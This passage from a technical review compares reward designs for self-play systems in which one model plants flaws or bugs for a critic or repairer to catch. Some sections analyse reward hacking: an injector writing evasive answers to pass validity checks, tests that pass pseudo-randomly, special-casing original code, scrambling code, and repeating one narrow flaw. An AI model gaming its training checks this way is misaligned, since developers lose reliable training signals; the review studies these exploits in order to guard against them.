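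A filter can also conflict with the reward. If a developer combined Yang and colleagues' reward with Huang and colleagues' filter, applied to catch rates, the filter would remove about 60% of the flaws from an injector that reached its target rate exactly, because the critic would catch those flaws fewer than three times in ten. If the true catch rate were one half, the filter would remove only 11%. A developer who aims for harder flaws therefore also needs to lower the filter's limits.

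### Rewarding the benefit of a tool

An intermediate success rate isn't the only way to define a useful task. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, train a model to answer questions about images with the help of Python tools. Their question writer earns

reward = success rate with tools − success rate without tools

The highest reward goes to a question that the solver always answers correctly with tools and never without them. The paper derives an approximation of this reward that includes the variance of the success rate with tools, and concludes that the reward favors questions the solver can learn from. But the approximation holds only when the success rates with and without tools are close. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, the reward is 0.90 and the approximation gives 0.28.

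At the maximum, every attempt with tools succeeds, so the solver has nothing more to learn from the question. They acknowledge this in their analysis, so before training the solver they discard questions that it always or never answers correctly with tools. This filter adds a flat band as a second step.

A developer could reward an injector in a similar way by comparing how often a critic catches a flaw when it can run the code and when it can only read it. The faulty search function would earn a high reward if the critic usually caught the error by testing a one-item list but missed it when reading the code. This would favor flaws that help the critic learn to run tests, but would not reward flaws that the critic finds equally often by reading.

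## What have experiments with such rewards found?

Only one published experiment appears to train a critic on flaws from an injector that is rewarded most when its flaws are caught only some of the time. The other evidence comes from models that repair bugs or answer questions. Most of these studies compare a trained injector with a frozen one, which shows whether training the injector helps but not whether the reward formula matters. Few studies have tested the formula by training the injector under different rewards.

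### A critic trained on planted hallucinations

Yang and colleagues train a critic to detect hallucinations, which are claims in a model's answer that a source document contradicts or doesn't support. The injector and the critic start as copies of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the main experiment, and then train separately.

Yang and colleagues first train the critic so that its detection rates are meaningful. They have the base model reason about answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked the hallucinated passages, and fine-tune the critic only on the reasoning that finds every marked passage. They don't train the injector beforehand, but simply instruct it to write plausible but incorrect answers.

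In each round, the injector writes wrong answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset and trains on rewards based on ten critic verdicts per answer. It then writes a new batch, and the critic's verdicts determine which of these answers go into the critic's training data. The faithful answers in that data come from the base model. Yang and colleagues train the critic with GRPO in groups of eight attempts. The injector and the critic each train on 10,000 examples per round.

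The table shows the F1 scores the critic then achieved on RAGTruth. F1 combines recall (the share of flawed answers the critic catches) with precision (the share of its error reports that are correct).

| Critic | Question answering | Summaries | Text from structured data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on its own reasoning | 68.0 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Then trained on human labels | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
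| Self-play, round 1 | 69.6 | 70.7 | 78.3 | 72.9 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 81.4 | 74.3 |

Self-play seems to have started from the critic in the first row, so it added 6.9 points over three rounds. It finished 4.2 points above the critic in the second row, which was trained with reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's human labels. Most of that lead comes from text based on structured data, where the lead is 9.2 points. The lead is 1.4 points on question answering, the only task in the self-play data.

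Average recall rose from 63.1% for the critic trained on human labels to 72.4%, while precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the critic reporting errors more readily. Yang and colleagues don't report the false-alarm rate, which would help show whether it does.

The gains are smaller for a critic that starts out stronger. Yang and colleagues also used human labels to fine-tune a critic that lists hallucinated passages without reasoning first. Its score rose from 78.9 to 80.5 after one round of self-play, and a version based on Llama-3.1-8B went from 77.3 to 78.4. Both versions scored higher before self-play than the reasoning critic did after three rounds.

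### Training the injector or freezing it

Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to find out whether the injector's training mattered. In one version they trained the injector as before, and in the other they used the untrained base model as the injector in both rounds, with the same total amount of reinforcement learning. They tested the critics on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 11 hallucination detection tasks.

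| Injector | Before self-play | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained each round | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Frozen | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The frozen injector was almost as useful in the first round. In the second, the critic got worse on all 11 tasks and finished 8.9 points below its starting score. Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains over several rounds come from the injector's development and not just from more training of the critic.

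It isn't clear why the critic got so much worse. If it caught every flaw, GRPO would give it no learning signal, and its score should level off rather than fall. One possible cause is mislabeled examples, since some faithful answers pass the validity check and are labeled "hallucinated". Once the critic catches nearly all the real flaws, these answers make up more of the groups with mixed verdicts, and training on them teaches the critic to object to correct work. Another possible cause is overfitting, which Chen and colleagues suspected when easy flaws made their critic worse.

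The two setups may also differ in more than the injector's training. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they filtered the frozen injector's answers by detection rate, as they did the trained injector's. They report no repeated runs either, so one unstable run could account for part of the drop.

Even if the result holds, it shows only that an injector should change between rounds. Yang and colleagues never trained the injector with a different reward for real flaws. An injector rewarded equally for every real flaw, or most for flaws the critic always missed, would also have changed between rounds.

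The trained injector also seems to have missed the catch rate that its formula rewards most. In a sample of 500 of its answers, only 91 earned a positive reward, and their average reward was 0.288. Under the formula, that means the critic caught these flaws about 71% of the time, far above the target of 23%. The critic therefore seems to have improved by practicing on flaws it usually caught, so the result is weak evidence about whether 23% or 50% is the better target.

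### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei and colleagues tested a similar reward on bug repair, with far more computing power. A single 32-billion-parameter model both injected and repaired bugs, with different instructions for each role. As the injector, it explored a code repository, worked out how to run the tests, and then removed code or reversed an earlier change. It also deleted or weakened tests that would reveal the bug.

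The same model also acts as the repairer, receiving the damaged repository and the missing tests. It typically makes eight attempts at each bug. Wei and colleagues leave some failed repairs in the code as new bugs and have the model try again, which gives it practice on mistakes like its own.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731. The benchmarks describe each issue in ordinary language, but the training bugs had no such descriptions, so some of what the model learned carried over. Throughout training, the self-play model also outscored a model that practiced on human-written issue descriptions and tests.

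Wei and colleagues also trained a model only to repair bugs, using valid and solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the model trained by self-play, which agrees with the frozen-injector result for hallucinations. But the repair-only model had neither new bugs to repair nor practice at planting them. They point out that planting a bug requires the model to find out what the tests cover and how the code can fail, which may make it better at repair.

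### Removing the solve rate from the reward

Wei and colleagues then tested the reward directly by comparing two versions. One was the injector's usual reward, which depends on the solve rate. The other gave 1 for any bug that passed the validity check and −1 for any that failed. Feedback about the solve rate gave "only a slight and largely negligible advantage".

The experiment could have missed a benefit of 1 or 2 percentage points at any one moment in training, but a benefit of 5 points would be hard to miss. The reported standard error is about 2 points for comparisons on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The reward comparison used all 1,231 tasks from both benchmarks, which would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points if the tasks are similarly noisy.

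They suggest that the injector has trouble learning from the solve rate because a single number doesn't show what made a bug hard. The number is also noisy. With eight attempts, bugs with true solve rates from 0.15 to 0.4 get average rewards between 0.24 and 0.37. The reward for one bug has a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, so the injector would need many bugs to learn which solve rate in that range gives the highest average reward. Larger differences in solve rate are easier to learn from. A bug at the target rate of 0.26 gets a higher reward than a bug with a solve rate of 0.5 in about 69% of comparisons and a lower one in about 19%.

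They also argue that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste compute but do no harm. This makes sense under GRPO, where a group of identical results has no effect, but it doesn't fit the drops that Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues saw when their critics trained on easy flaws. The validity checks may explain the difference. Tests confirm that a planted bug breaks the code, so an easy bug still has a correct label, though it teaches the model little. The checks for hallucinations and reasoning errors are less reliable, and the wrong labels they let through can teach the model something false.

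The injector also kept changing when its reward ignored the solve rate, because it shared its weights with the repairing model, so the result is compatible with the frozen-injector experiment. An injector may need to develop alongside the critic without needing a reward for a particular detection rate. A developer who trains the two models separately, as Yang and colleagues do, wouldn't get this shared development automatically.

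The injector's instructions had a clearer effect than the solve rate. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and repair improved least. Repair improved more when they told the model to remove substantial pieces of code, and most when some of the instructions had it reverse past changes instead. The reward already penalized bugs that the repairing model always fixed, but this wasn't enough to prevent trivial changes.

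### Four rewards for writing questions

Liu and colleagues found larger differences between rewards in their question-writing system. They compared four rewards for the question writer by measuring the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 11 reasoning benchmarks, which was 35.8 before training. The table also lists the success rate each reward targets with the eight attempts they use.

| Question writer's reward | Target rate | Mathematics | General reasoning | Overall |
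|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x, with 0 at x = 0 (from *Absolute Zero*) | 0.26 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 40.7 |
| Flat band | 0.50 | 48.6 | 31.6 | 41.4 |
| Tent (from *R-Zero*) | 0.50 | 50.0 | 33.9 | 43.6 |
| Variance reward | 0.50 | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model learns best from questions it answers correctly about half the time. The only reward with a target below one half has the lowest score in the table, which seems to support this.

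But that row probably doesn't test the reward alone. Its scores on all 11 benchmarks are identical to those of the complete *Absolute Zero* system in the paper's main results. That system trains on programming puzzles instead of questions from documents and uses a different training algorithm. Two separate training runs would almost never give the same 11 scores, so Liu and colleagues may have reused that system's scores. If so, the 4.2-point gap between the first and last rows could come from the documents or the algorithm.

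The other three rewards all have a target of one half, yet their scores differ by up to 3.5 points, perhaps because the incentives differ in strength. With eight attempts, a question with a true success rate of 0.2 earns 84% of the highest average reward under the flat band, 63% under the variance reward and 54% under the tent. The flat band therefore gives the question writer the least reason to avoid hard questions, and it had the lowest score of the three. But the tent, which gives the strongest reason, scored lower than the variance reward.

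The tent reward may have done worse because, as Liu and colleagues describe it, it measures agreement with the most common answer, while the variance reward measures accuracy. If they implemented the tent that way, the two rewards differ in what they measure as well as in the shape of their curves.

Chance could also explain some of the differences. The variance reward beat the tent on all 11 benchmarks, and the tent beat the flat band on all 11, but all the scores for a reward seem to come from a single trained model, so one lucky training run could raise all of them. The paper has no error bars. What appears to be the same system scored 44.9 in this experiment and 43.9 in another, a difference nearly as large as the one between the tent and the variance reward.

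Liu and colleagues also compared their trained question writer with a larger, untrained one, Qwen3-32B-Instruct. All four models they tested scored 1.9 to 4.2 points higher with the trained writer. But Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher with the larger untrained writer (43.0) than with a writer trained with the flat band (41.4). Training an injector with a weak incentive may therefore be less useful than using a stronger model without training.

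### Rewarding bugs that a teacher can fix

All these rewards give little or nothing for a task that the learner always fails. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses some of these tasks by adding a teacher, a second model that also tries to repair each bug but isn't trained. If the teacher repairs a bug that the learner always fails to repair, the teacher's repair can serve as an example.

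In an early test, the student tried four times to fix each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on 3, so about 79% of the bugs gave no learning signal. The teacher fixed 17 of the 47 at least once in four attempts, and 9 at least twice.

Training has two steps. The student first learns to imitate the teacher's successful repairs of bugs that the student never fixed but the teacher fixed in at least half of its attempts. The student then tries the bugs again and trains with GRPO on those it sometimes fixes, but less often than the teacher. The injector gets a reward of 1 for a valid bug that qualifies for either step and 0 for a valid bug that doesn't. Invalid edits can bring a penalty of up to 1.

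If a bug qualifies, the size of the gap between teacher and student doesn't affect the reward. When the teacher and student each make four attempts, a bug earns a reward under the following conditions.

| Student's successes | Teacher's successes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 2 or more |
| 2 | 3 or more |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | No reward possible |

For a given number of teacher successes, the injector never gains from making the bug easier for the student. In this respect, the reward is closer to a zero-sum reward than to one that peaks when the student succeeds half the time. The teacher screens out impossible bugs, so the reward doesn't have to fall to zero when the student always fails. A similar system for critics could reward a flaw that one critic never catches, as long as a second critic reliably finds it.

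Liang and colleagues started with 101 real software issues and compared their method with their own version of Wei and colleagues' self-play method. They also tested the self-play method with a teacher added. The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Pro and on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
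| Self-play | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with a teacher | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| *SWE-growth* | 31.7% | 17.2% |

They report that the advantage over self-play with a teacher is statistically significant on both benchmarks. But they trained each model only once and evaluated it three times, so the significance test doesn't account for differences between training runs. The training sets were also very small. In the first round after the initial setup, GRPO used only nine groups of repairs.

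The two methods with a teacher differ in both the injector's reward and the bugs the student trains on. A separate experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of bugs for GRPO matters. When Liang and colleagues trained on every bug with mixed results, not just those where the teacher did better, the score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 30.2% to 29.9% in the first round and from 31.7% to 31.0% in the second. The two methods differed by 1.0 and 1.8 points in those rounds, so subtracting these drops leaves 0.7 and 1.1 points. The reward could account for some of that remainder, but so could the choice of teacher examples, differences from earlier rounds, or chance.

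*SWE-growth* achieved this improvement with 98.4 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) over all rounds, compared with 100.5 million for self-play with a teacher. The teacher accounted for about 57 million of the tokens in *SWE-growth*, which cost roughly $15 at the listed prices. Self-play without a teacher wouldn't have this expense, but Liang and colleagues don't report its total cost.

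A stronger teacher wasn't always better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 51.2% of SWE-bench Pro, compared with 38.5% for the default teacher, but the student trained with it reached only 31.1%. To help, a teacher only needs to solve some tasks that the student fails. In another test, a teacher that solved slightly fewer tasks than the untrained student still raised the student's score from 195 to 208 out of 688.

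Training the injector made its bugs easier on average. The student fixed 24.0% of the trained injector's bugs in all four attempts, compared with 8.7% of the frozen injector's, and the teacher's rate rose from 39.1% to 60.0%. The student had mixed results on 9 of the trained injector's bugs and 10 of the frozen injector's. The teacher did better than the student on all 9 from the trained injector but only 6 of the 10 from the frozen one. The injector may have learned to plant bugs that the teacher could fix reliably, as its reward encourages, but judging by the percentages, each sample had only about 25 bugs.

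### Do the reward experiments conflict?

Wei and colleagues found that the solve rate hardly mattered to the reward, while Liu and colleagues found differences of several points between formulas. Both groups train one model in two roles and typically use eight attempts per task, so neither shared weights nor the number of attempts explains the disagreement.

The two studies tested different things, however. Wei and colleagues compared a reward with a target of 0.26 against one that ignores difficulty. Liu and colleagues didn't test a reward that ignores difficulty, and their three clean comparisons all use a target of 0.5. Both results could be correct if a low target adds little to a validity-only reward while a strong incentive towards 0.5 adds more, but neither study tested this directly.

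Questions may also be easier to adjust than bugs. A question writer can make a question harder by adding a step of reasoning. A bug injector has less control, because the difficulty of a repair depends on the surrounding code and on how clearly the tests point to the fault. The question writer was also trained for more updates, 640 compared with 150. Flaws injected for a critic to find could resemble either case, since changing a number in a short calculation has a fairly predictable effect but removing a check from a large program may not.

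Wei and colleagues' result is the more convincing of the two because they changed only the reward, reported the noise in their evaluation, and found little benefit from a feature of their own system. Liu and colleagues found that their own reward worked best, but a second training run might change the margins.

Small comparisons can mislead. In *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026), adversarial training seemed to give a 29% advantage on one measure of robustness with a sample of 18, but a slight disadvantage with a sample of 29. The experiments on bugs and questions used much larger benchmarks, but most of them used only one training run for each reward, so they can't show how much results vary between runs.

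### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same critic under both a zero-sum reward and a reward that peaks near half detection. Juneja and colleagues reward their injector most for escaping detection, while Yang and colleagues favor partial detection, and neither group tested both kinds of reward. The two papers use different models, tasks and validity checks, so comparing their results wouldn't show which reward is better.

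Changing the values in the reward of Juneja and colleagues wouldn't be enough to run the comparison. Their injector's reward depends on a single verdict for each flaw. If a miss earns A and a catch earns B, the average reward is

A(1 − d) + Bd

This is a straight line in d, so it is highest at d = 0 or d = 1, or the same everywhere if A equals B. A reward that peaks in between needs at least two verdicts on each flaw, so it takes more compute. A fair test would give the zero-sum version the same amount of compute, for example by training it on more flaws.

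The test would also have to separate the effect of the reward from that of the filter that selects the critic's training data. Yang and colleagues use detection rates for both. Bae and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems suggests that a filter alone can help. If a zero-sum injector produces enough variety, a filter could remove the flaws the critic always misses and leave a useful training set. The reward would then mainly affect how many flaws the injector has to produce before enough pass the filter.

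The difference might also be too small for current benchmarks to measure. If a comparison on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2 points, reducing the error to 0.7 points would take about 4,000 tasks. Researchers would also need several training runs for each reward, because adding tasks reduces only the noise in the evaluation. They should also test a validity-only reward, since the results from Wei and colleagues suggest that it could do about as well as either of the others.

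## How can an injector reach the target rate without producing useful flaws?

An injector that earns the most when the critic catches a flaw about half the time has no reason to plant flaws that nobody could find. But the detection rate doesn't show why the critic catches a flaw only sometimes. The critic may be close to learning how to find it, raising false alarms about correct work, or guessing because it lacks a fact it needs. Even a useful flaw teaches the critic little if the injector plants the same kind thousands of times.

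### Correct work that draws false alarms

Without a validity check, the formula of Yang and colleagues would give a reward of 0.8 to a harmless edit that the critic wrongly flags in two of ten attempts. With ten attempts, even a harmless edit that the critic flags 4% of the time would earn about 0.30 on average, the same as a real flaw that the critic catches 70% of the time.

Yang and colleagues' validity check accepts an answer that passes either of two tests. An answer passes the first if it omits the correct answer to the question. A program searches for the exact words, and a language model then checks for abbreviations and other names for the same thing. An answer passes the second if a name-recognition program finds a name in it that appears in neither the question nor the source document.

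An answer can pass the first gate by omitting the correct answer, without containing any error. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks for the year in which the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy died. A reply that names William Crookes and calls him a prominent chemist, but gives no year, passes the gate although it contains no hallucination. The injector learned to write such evasive answers, so the researchers added a penalty of −1 for them and for refusals. They find refusals by keyword and ask the base model to recognize evasive answers.

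They then tested the injector with and without these safeguards on 500 examples. They counted the answers that earned a positive reward and judged ten answers from each version by hand.

| Safeguards | Hallucinated, of ten | Answers with a positive reward | Average reward of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and penalty | 9 | 91 | 0.288 |
| Gates only | 7 | 277 | 0.333 |
| Penalty only | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |
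| Neither | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |

Without the gates, the injector seems to have stopped producing hallucinations almost entirely. The sample is only ten answers, but chance is very unlikely to explain a drop from nine to zero. Chance could easily explain the difference between nine and seven, so the better evidence for the penalty is that the number of rewarded answers tripled without it. Yang and colleagues don't report how well critics learned from each version's answers, so the experiment measures the quality of the training data but not the harm to the critic.

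The average reward of 1.000 doesn't fit Yang and colleagues' published formula. With ten attempts, the formula gives at most 0.9, for an answer that the critic flags once, and it makes an exception for an answer that the critic never flags, which earns 0. An average of 1.000 means that essentially every answer earned 1, which is what 1 − x gives at x = 0 without the exception. Yang and colleagues say the failure occurs because the critic doesn't flag faithful answers, so they earn a high reward, which also fits a formula without the exception. The paper doesn't explain the figure, but they may have left the exception out of these runs. If so, the collapse shows a weakness of giving the highest reward for complete evasion and is only indirect evidence about rewards for partial detection. The exception would reduce the reward for faithful answers, but they would still sometimes earn a high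 reward if the critic falsely flagged even a few percent of them.

The gates can also miss real hallucinations. An answer that includes the correct name and date but reverses who did what may pass neither gate and earn nothing. The reward therefore pushes the injector toward wrong short answers and unfamiliar names, which leaves the critic with less practice on other errors.

### How accurate does the check have to be?

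A theoretical result in *Rate or Fate?* might suggest that a mediocre check is good enough. In its model of GRPO, if the checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, noisy rewards only slow training. If it is more likely to accept a wrong answer, accuracy falls towards zero. Experiments that added noise to the rewards of a small model writing Python programs showed the same pattern.

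But the result assumes that the checker's errors are random across attempts at the same task. When a harmless edit passes the validity check, its label is wrong for every attempt, so training rewards the critic each time it wrongly flags that edit. The errors aren't random across edits either, because the injector's reward pushes it toward the kinds of harmless edit that the check accepts.

Language models used as the check have known weaknesses of this kind. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) tested whether length, formatting or tone sway models that judge answers, using 50 examples of each. All the judges became more robust when given a rubric, a list of specific criteria. A rubric for planted flaws could require the judge to identify the wrong claim and the evidence that contradicts it. This would help only if the judge could verify the evidence.

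Labels can also become less accurate as the tasks get harder. Huang and colleagues' system treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) reports that the accuracy of these labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. The reward measures only agreement, so it can't reflect the decline.

### Comparing with a clean copy

When the injector edits existing work, developers can add a second safeguard by also running the critic on the original. They could base the reward on how much more often the critic objects to the edited version, so that an edit gets no reward if the critic objects equally often to both.

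With ten attempts at each version, though, the difference is noisy. If the critic has a 40% chance of objecting to either version, it will object to the altered one at least two more times than to the original in about a quarter of cases. The comparison also fails if a harmless edit looks suspicious. A critic might accept the familiar way of finding the middle of a list but object to an unusual, correct one. The difference would then be large, and only an independent validity check could show that the edit was harmless.

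### Flaws that the critic can only guess at

A validity check can't exclude the wrong tax rate in the payroll program, because the flaw is real. The injector could keep earning nearly the full reward for it while the critic guessed.

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* gives an example from Minecraft. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If it starts there 20% of the time, its success rate can't exceed 20%, even after it has mastered the task. A rule that selects tasks with intermediate success rates would keep choosing this one, even though the agent has nothing left to learn from it. The same could happen with a critic that sees a random part of a large program. If the faulty file is visible in one attempt out of five, even a perfect critic catches the flaw only 20% of the time, which is close to the target rate of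 23% under Yang and colleagues' formula.

Researchers who study curiosity in reinforcement learning call the same trap the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for reaching situations it can't yet predict can keep earning that reward from a television with random channels, which never becomes predictable. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently after a long time. The paper points out that even without true randomness, an agent can fall into the same trap if it sees only part of its surroundings. A critic without the correct tax rate is in that position.

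Rewarding learning progress would avoid the trap in principle. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards an agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction error. It tests this on a grid where one half shows a fresh random pattern on each visit, so the prediction error there can never fall below a known minimum. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) also tests a measure of progress on tasks with known amounts of unavoidable noise. A developer could borrow this design by planting some flaws that the critic cannot identify and checking whether the injector's reward favors them. However, measuring a critic's progress remains resource-intensive.

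A remedy that takes fewer resources is to check that a solver with the right information could succeed. In *Search Self-play* (2025), a model writes questions that a solver must answer by searching for documents. The system keeps a question only if the solver answers it correctly when given the documents that the question writer found. This removes questions that the evidence doesn't answer, and the solver still has to find the evidence itself when it attempts the questions that remain.

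The extra information must be something the critic could have obtained on its own. If a developer showed the critic the original payroll program, the critic could spot the changed tax rate by comparing the two versions, and the flaw would pass the test. But the critic wouldn't have the original when it examined real programs. A better test would supply the official tax table, provided the critic could look it up during training. Otherwise, a developer could ask a stronger critic to find the flaw from the same input, as *SWE-growth* uses a teacher to screen out impossible repairs. This test would reject a flaw that both models miss, even if a better critic could find it.

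The comparison with a clean copy also works here. A critic without information about the correct tax rate should flag the right rate about as often as the wrong one, so a reward based on the difference would be close to zero. The comparison wouldn't work for the file that is visible only one time in five, because the critic would flag the altered program 20% of the time and perhaps never flag the original. The difference would then be 0.2, and the flaw would still earn a reward.

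### An injector that controls its own solve rate

Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable injector could always reach its target while the repairing model learned nothing. This is a thought experiment about bug repair, and they don't report seeing it in their training runs.

If the reward is highest at some solve rate p, whatever the bug is, an injector with enough freedom can maximize it by making every attempt succeed with probability p. The simplest way is to write a test that passes at random. Wei and colleagues consider several rules that might prevent this and describe a way around each one.

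If the developer requires tests to give consistent results, the injector can make a test pass or fail based on a pseudo-random number derived from the text of the submitted code. The same repair then always gets the same result, but different repairs can get different ones. If the original code has to pass, the injector can add a special case to the test that recognizes that code and passes it. If the developer doesn't let the injector change the tests, the injector can put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the whole codebase so that nobody can find it.

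The last version works only if the repairing model can't undo the scrambling. That model could still make the program worse, but it has no reason to, so its best response is to leave the code alone. Wei and colleagues concede in a footnote that the strategy isn't strictly dominant (best whatever the opponent does), because it depends on how the repairing model responds. They also think even a superintelligent injector might never find the strategy if it doesn't understand its own situation.

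The trick with the tests doesn't carry over directly to a critic. Tests decide whether a repair succeeds, so an injector that controls the tests controls the solve rate. A critic succeeds if its verdict matches the label the developer assigned in advance, so the injector can't make the outcome random after the critic has answered.

A test with random results could still make the validity check count a harmless edit as a bug. If the test passes half the time, it passes before the edit and fails afterwards in a quarter of cases. A developer could run the test five times on each version and require five passes followed by five failures, which would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time. But repetition doesn't help if the result depends on the text of the code, because each version then gives the same result every time. It is safer to use tests that the injector didn't write. Wei and colleagues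 require the test files to exist in the original repository, although their injector still writes the script that runs them.

An injector could also scramble code to make the critic guess, but this exploit is less stable against a critic than against a model that repairs code. If only the flawed programs are scrambled, the critic can learn to report an error whenever code is unreadable. The detection rate then rises towards 1 and the injector's reward disappears, although the critic has learned a useless shortcut. If the flawless programs are equally unreadable, the shortcut fails and the critic goes back to guessing. A developer can avoid both problems by rejecting edits that change much more of the program than the flaw requires.

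### One narrow kind of flaw

Wei and colleagues describe a second strategy that needs much less control over the task. A "tunnel-vision" injector finds one feature that makes a task harder and keeps adjusting it. If the solver has trouble with long multiplication, for example, the injector can lengthen the numbers each time the solver improves. They assume that the solver can't keep improving at any single task forever. Once the solver reaches its limit, the injector can hold it at the target rate without teaching it anything about other kinds of problem.

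The same applies to critics, with almost no change. An injector could plant the same wrong comparison in increasingly long functions, or the same slip in increasingly long calculations. Each flaw would be real, and the critic could in principle find it, so neither a validity check nor a clean copy would expose the problem.

Another version of the strategy joins several tasks of medium difficulty and requires the solver to complete all of them. For a critic, the effect depends on what counts as a catch. If a program contains three unrelated flaws, each with a detection rate of 0.8, a critic that has to find all three succeeds 51% of the time. If the critic only has to report that something is wrong, extra flaws make its job easier, and three flaws with a detection rate of 0.2 each give a combined rate of 49%. Either way, an injector could reach a target near one half without planting a new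 kind of flaw.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *R-Diverse* that Huang and colleagues' question-writing system repeated itself despite its penalty for near-copies. They asked GPT-4o whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% during training, while the penalty fell.

The penalty failed for two reasons. It compares questions only within the current batch, so the question writer can repeat earlier questions in the next round. It also compares wording. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about cars and wheels, but both require the same pair of equations.

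Li and colleagues address the first problem by storing the questions from all earlier rounds. They penalize a new question for being too close to any one of them, and also for being too close to the whole collection. For the second problem, they have a model translate each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, and then measure how similar the programs are. The two puzzles become nearly identical programs because the generic names remove the references to chickens and cars.

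With a 4-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues' method reached an average of 49.1 on seven mathematics benchmarks after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. *R-Diverse* reached 52.6 after five rounds, but only 49.6 without the memory penalty and 50.5 when it went back to comparing wording. The solver's success rate on each new set of questions stayed between 47% and 51%, so the penalties didn't push the question writer away from its target.

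The remedy is only partial, since GPT-4o still judged 53% of the questions to be repeats at the end. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that translation into code may not work for subjects that are hard to formalize. Many hallucinations would involve such subjects. For planted bugs, developers could compare the edits, but a swapped variable in a sorting function and one in a payroll program may call for different reasoning. A measure that treats them as repeats would discourage useful practice.

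### Giving the injector better instructions

A capable injector could defeat the reward, so Wei and colleagues recommend against running self-play without limits. They suggest basing the injector's tasks on a large, varied collection of real code and keeping the injector close to the strategy in its initial instructions. It can still learn to pass the validity check and roughly judge difficulty.

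The initial instructions therefore matter, because an injector that starts with trivial one-line bugs and stays close to that strategy will keep producing them. The instructions to remove code also told the injector to make small fixes so the project still ran. The repairing model then had to work out what the missing code did and how other parts of the program used it. Reversing past changes improved repair further, and it can bring back a mistake that a programmer once made.

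Their instructions also prohibit the injector from leaving comments that reveal the bug or contain the correct code. Wei and colleagues erase the project's history before the repair begins, so that the model can't look up the answer. A critic would need the same precautions, since it could otherwise catch flaws by noticing traces of the injection.

Removing large sections of code may work less well for critics than for models that repair code. A missing feature can be obvious to a reader even if it is hard to rebuild, or impossible to notice if nothing in the remaining code refers to it. Reversing past changes seems more promising for critics, but Wei and colleagues tested only repair. Staying close to the instructions also limits how far the injector can adapt as the critic improves.

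### Rewarding disagreement between models

All these exploits are easier when the reward depends on one model's uncertainty, because the injector can take advantage of that model's particular habits. Selvendran and Zhang add a second term to Huang and colleagues' reward for question writers, based on whether three solvers disagree. Two of the solvers are the same trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with different amounts of randomness in their sampling. The third is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Each solver answers ten times, and its most common answer becomes its vote. The reward is

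reward = min(p, 1 − p) + 0.5 × D − repetition penalty

where p is the share of all thirty answers that match the most common one. D measures disagreement between the three votes. It is the entropy of the votes divided by log 3, which gives 0 if all three agree, 0.58 for a two-to-one split and 1 if all three differ.

On three sets of competition problems, the solver trained on the resulting questions scored an average of 1.34 points higher than one trained with Huang and colleagues' reward, with gains ranging from 1.20 to 1.48 points. On GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, its score fell by 0.60 points. The new reward took about three times as many GPU-hours to compute.

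This is weak evidence for the reward itself. The baseline was a solver from the first round of Huang and colleagues' method, while Selvendran and Zhang ran an additional round with their own reward, so some of the gain may come from the extra round. Selvendran and Zhang also tested only one additional round, so they can't show whether disagreement prevents the decline that Li and colleagues saw after the third round.

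They suggest that disagreement encourages variety, because the repetition penalty stayed close to zero. But the same word-based penalty fell in Li and colleagues' tests while the questions became more repetitive.

The formula can also reward questions that the trained solver has already mastered. Suppose the two Qwen solvers always give the right answer and the Llama model always gives the same wrong one. Then p is 0.67, and the reward before the penalty is 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62. A question that all three solvers answer correctly half the time, with the same winning vote, earns only 0.50. Under GRPO, the Qwen model would learn a great deal from this second question but nothing from the first.

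Rewarding error injectors for disagreement among critics would have further drawbacks. If a harmless edit triggers a false alarm from only one of three critics, their votes split and the injector is rewarded. The injector would also often be rewarded for flaws that the critics can only guess at, because three votes decided by coin toss disagree 75% of the time. A developer who runs several critics could instead reward a flaw only if the trained critic sometimes misses it and another critic reliably identifies it and accepts the clean copy.

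## How should the target be set and adjusted over rounds?

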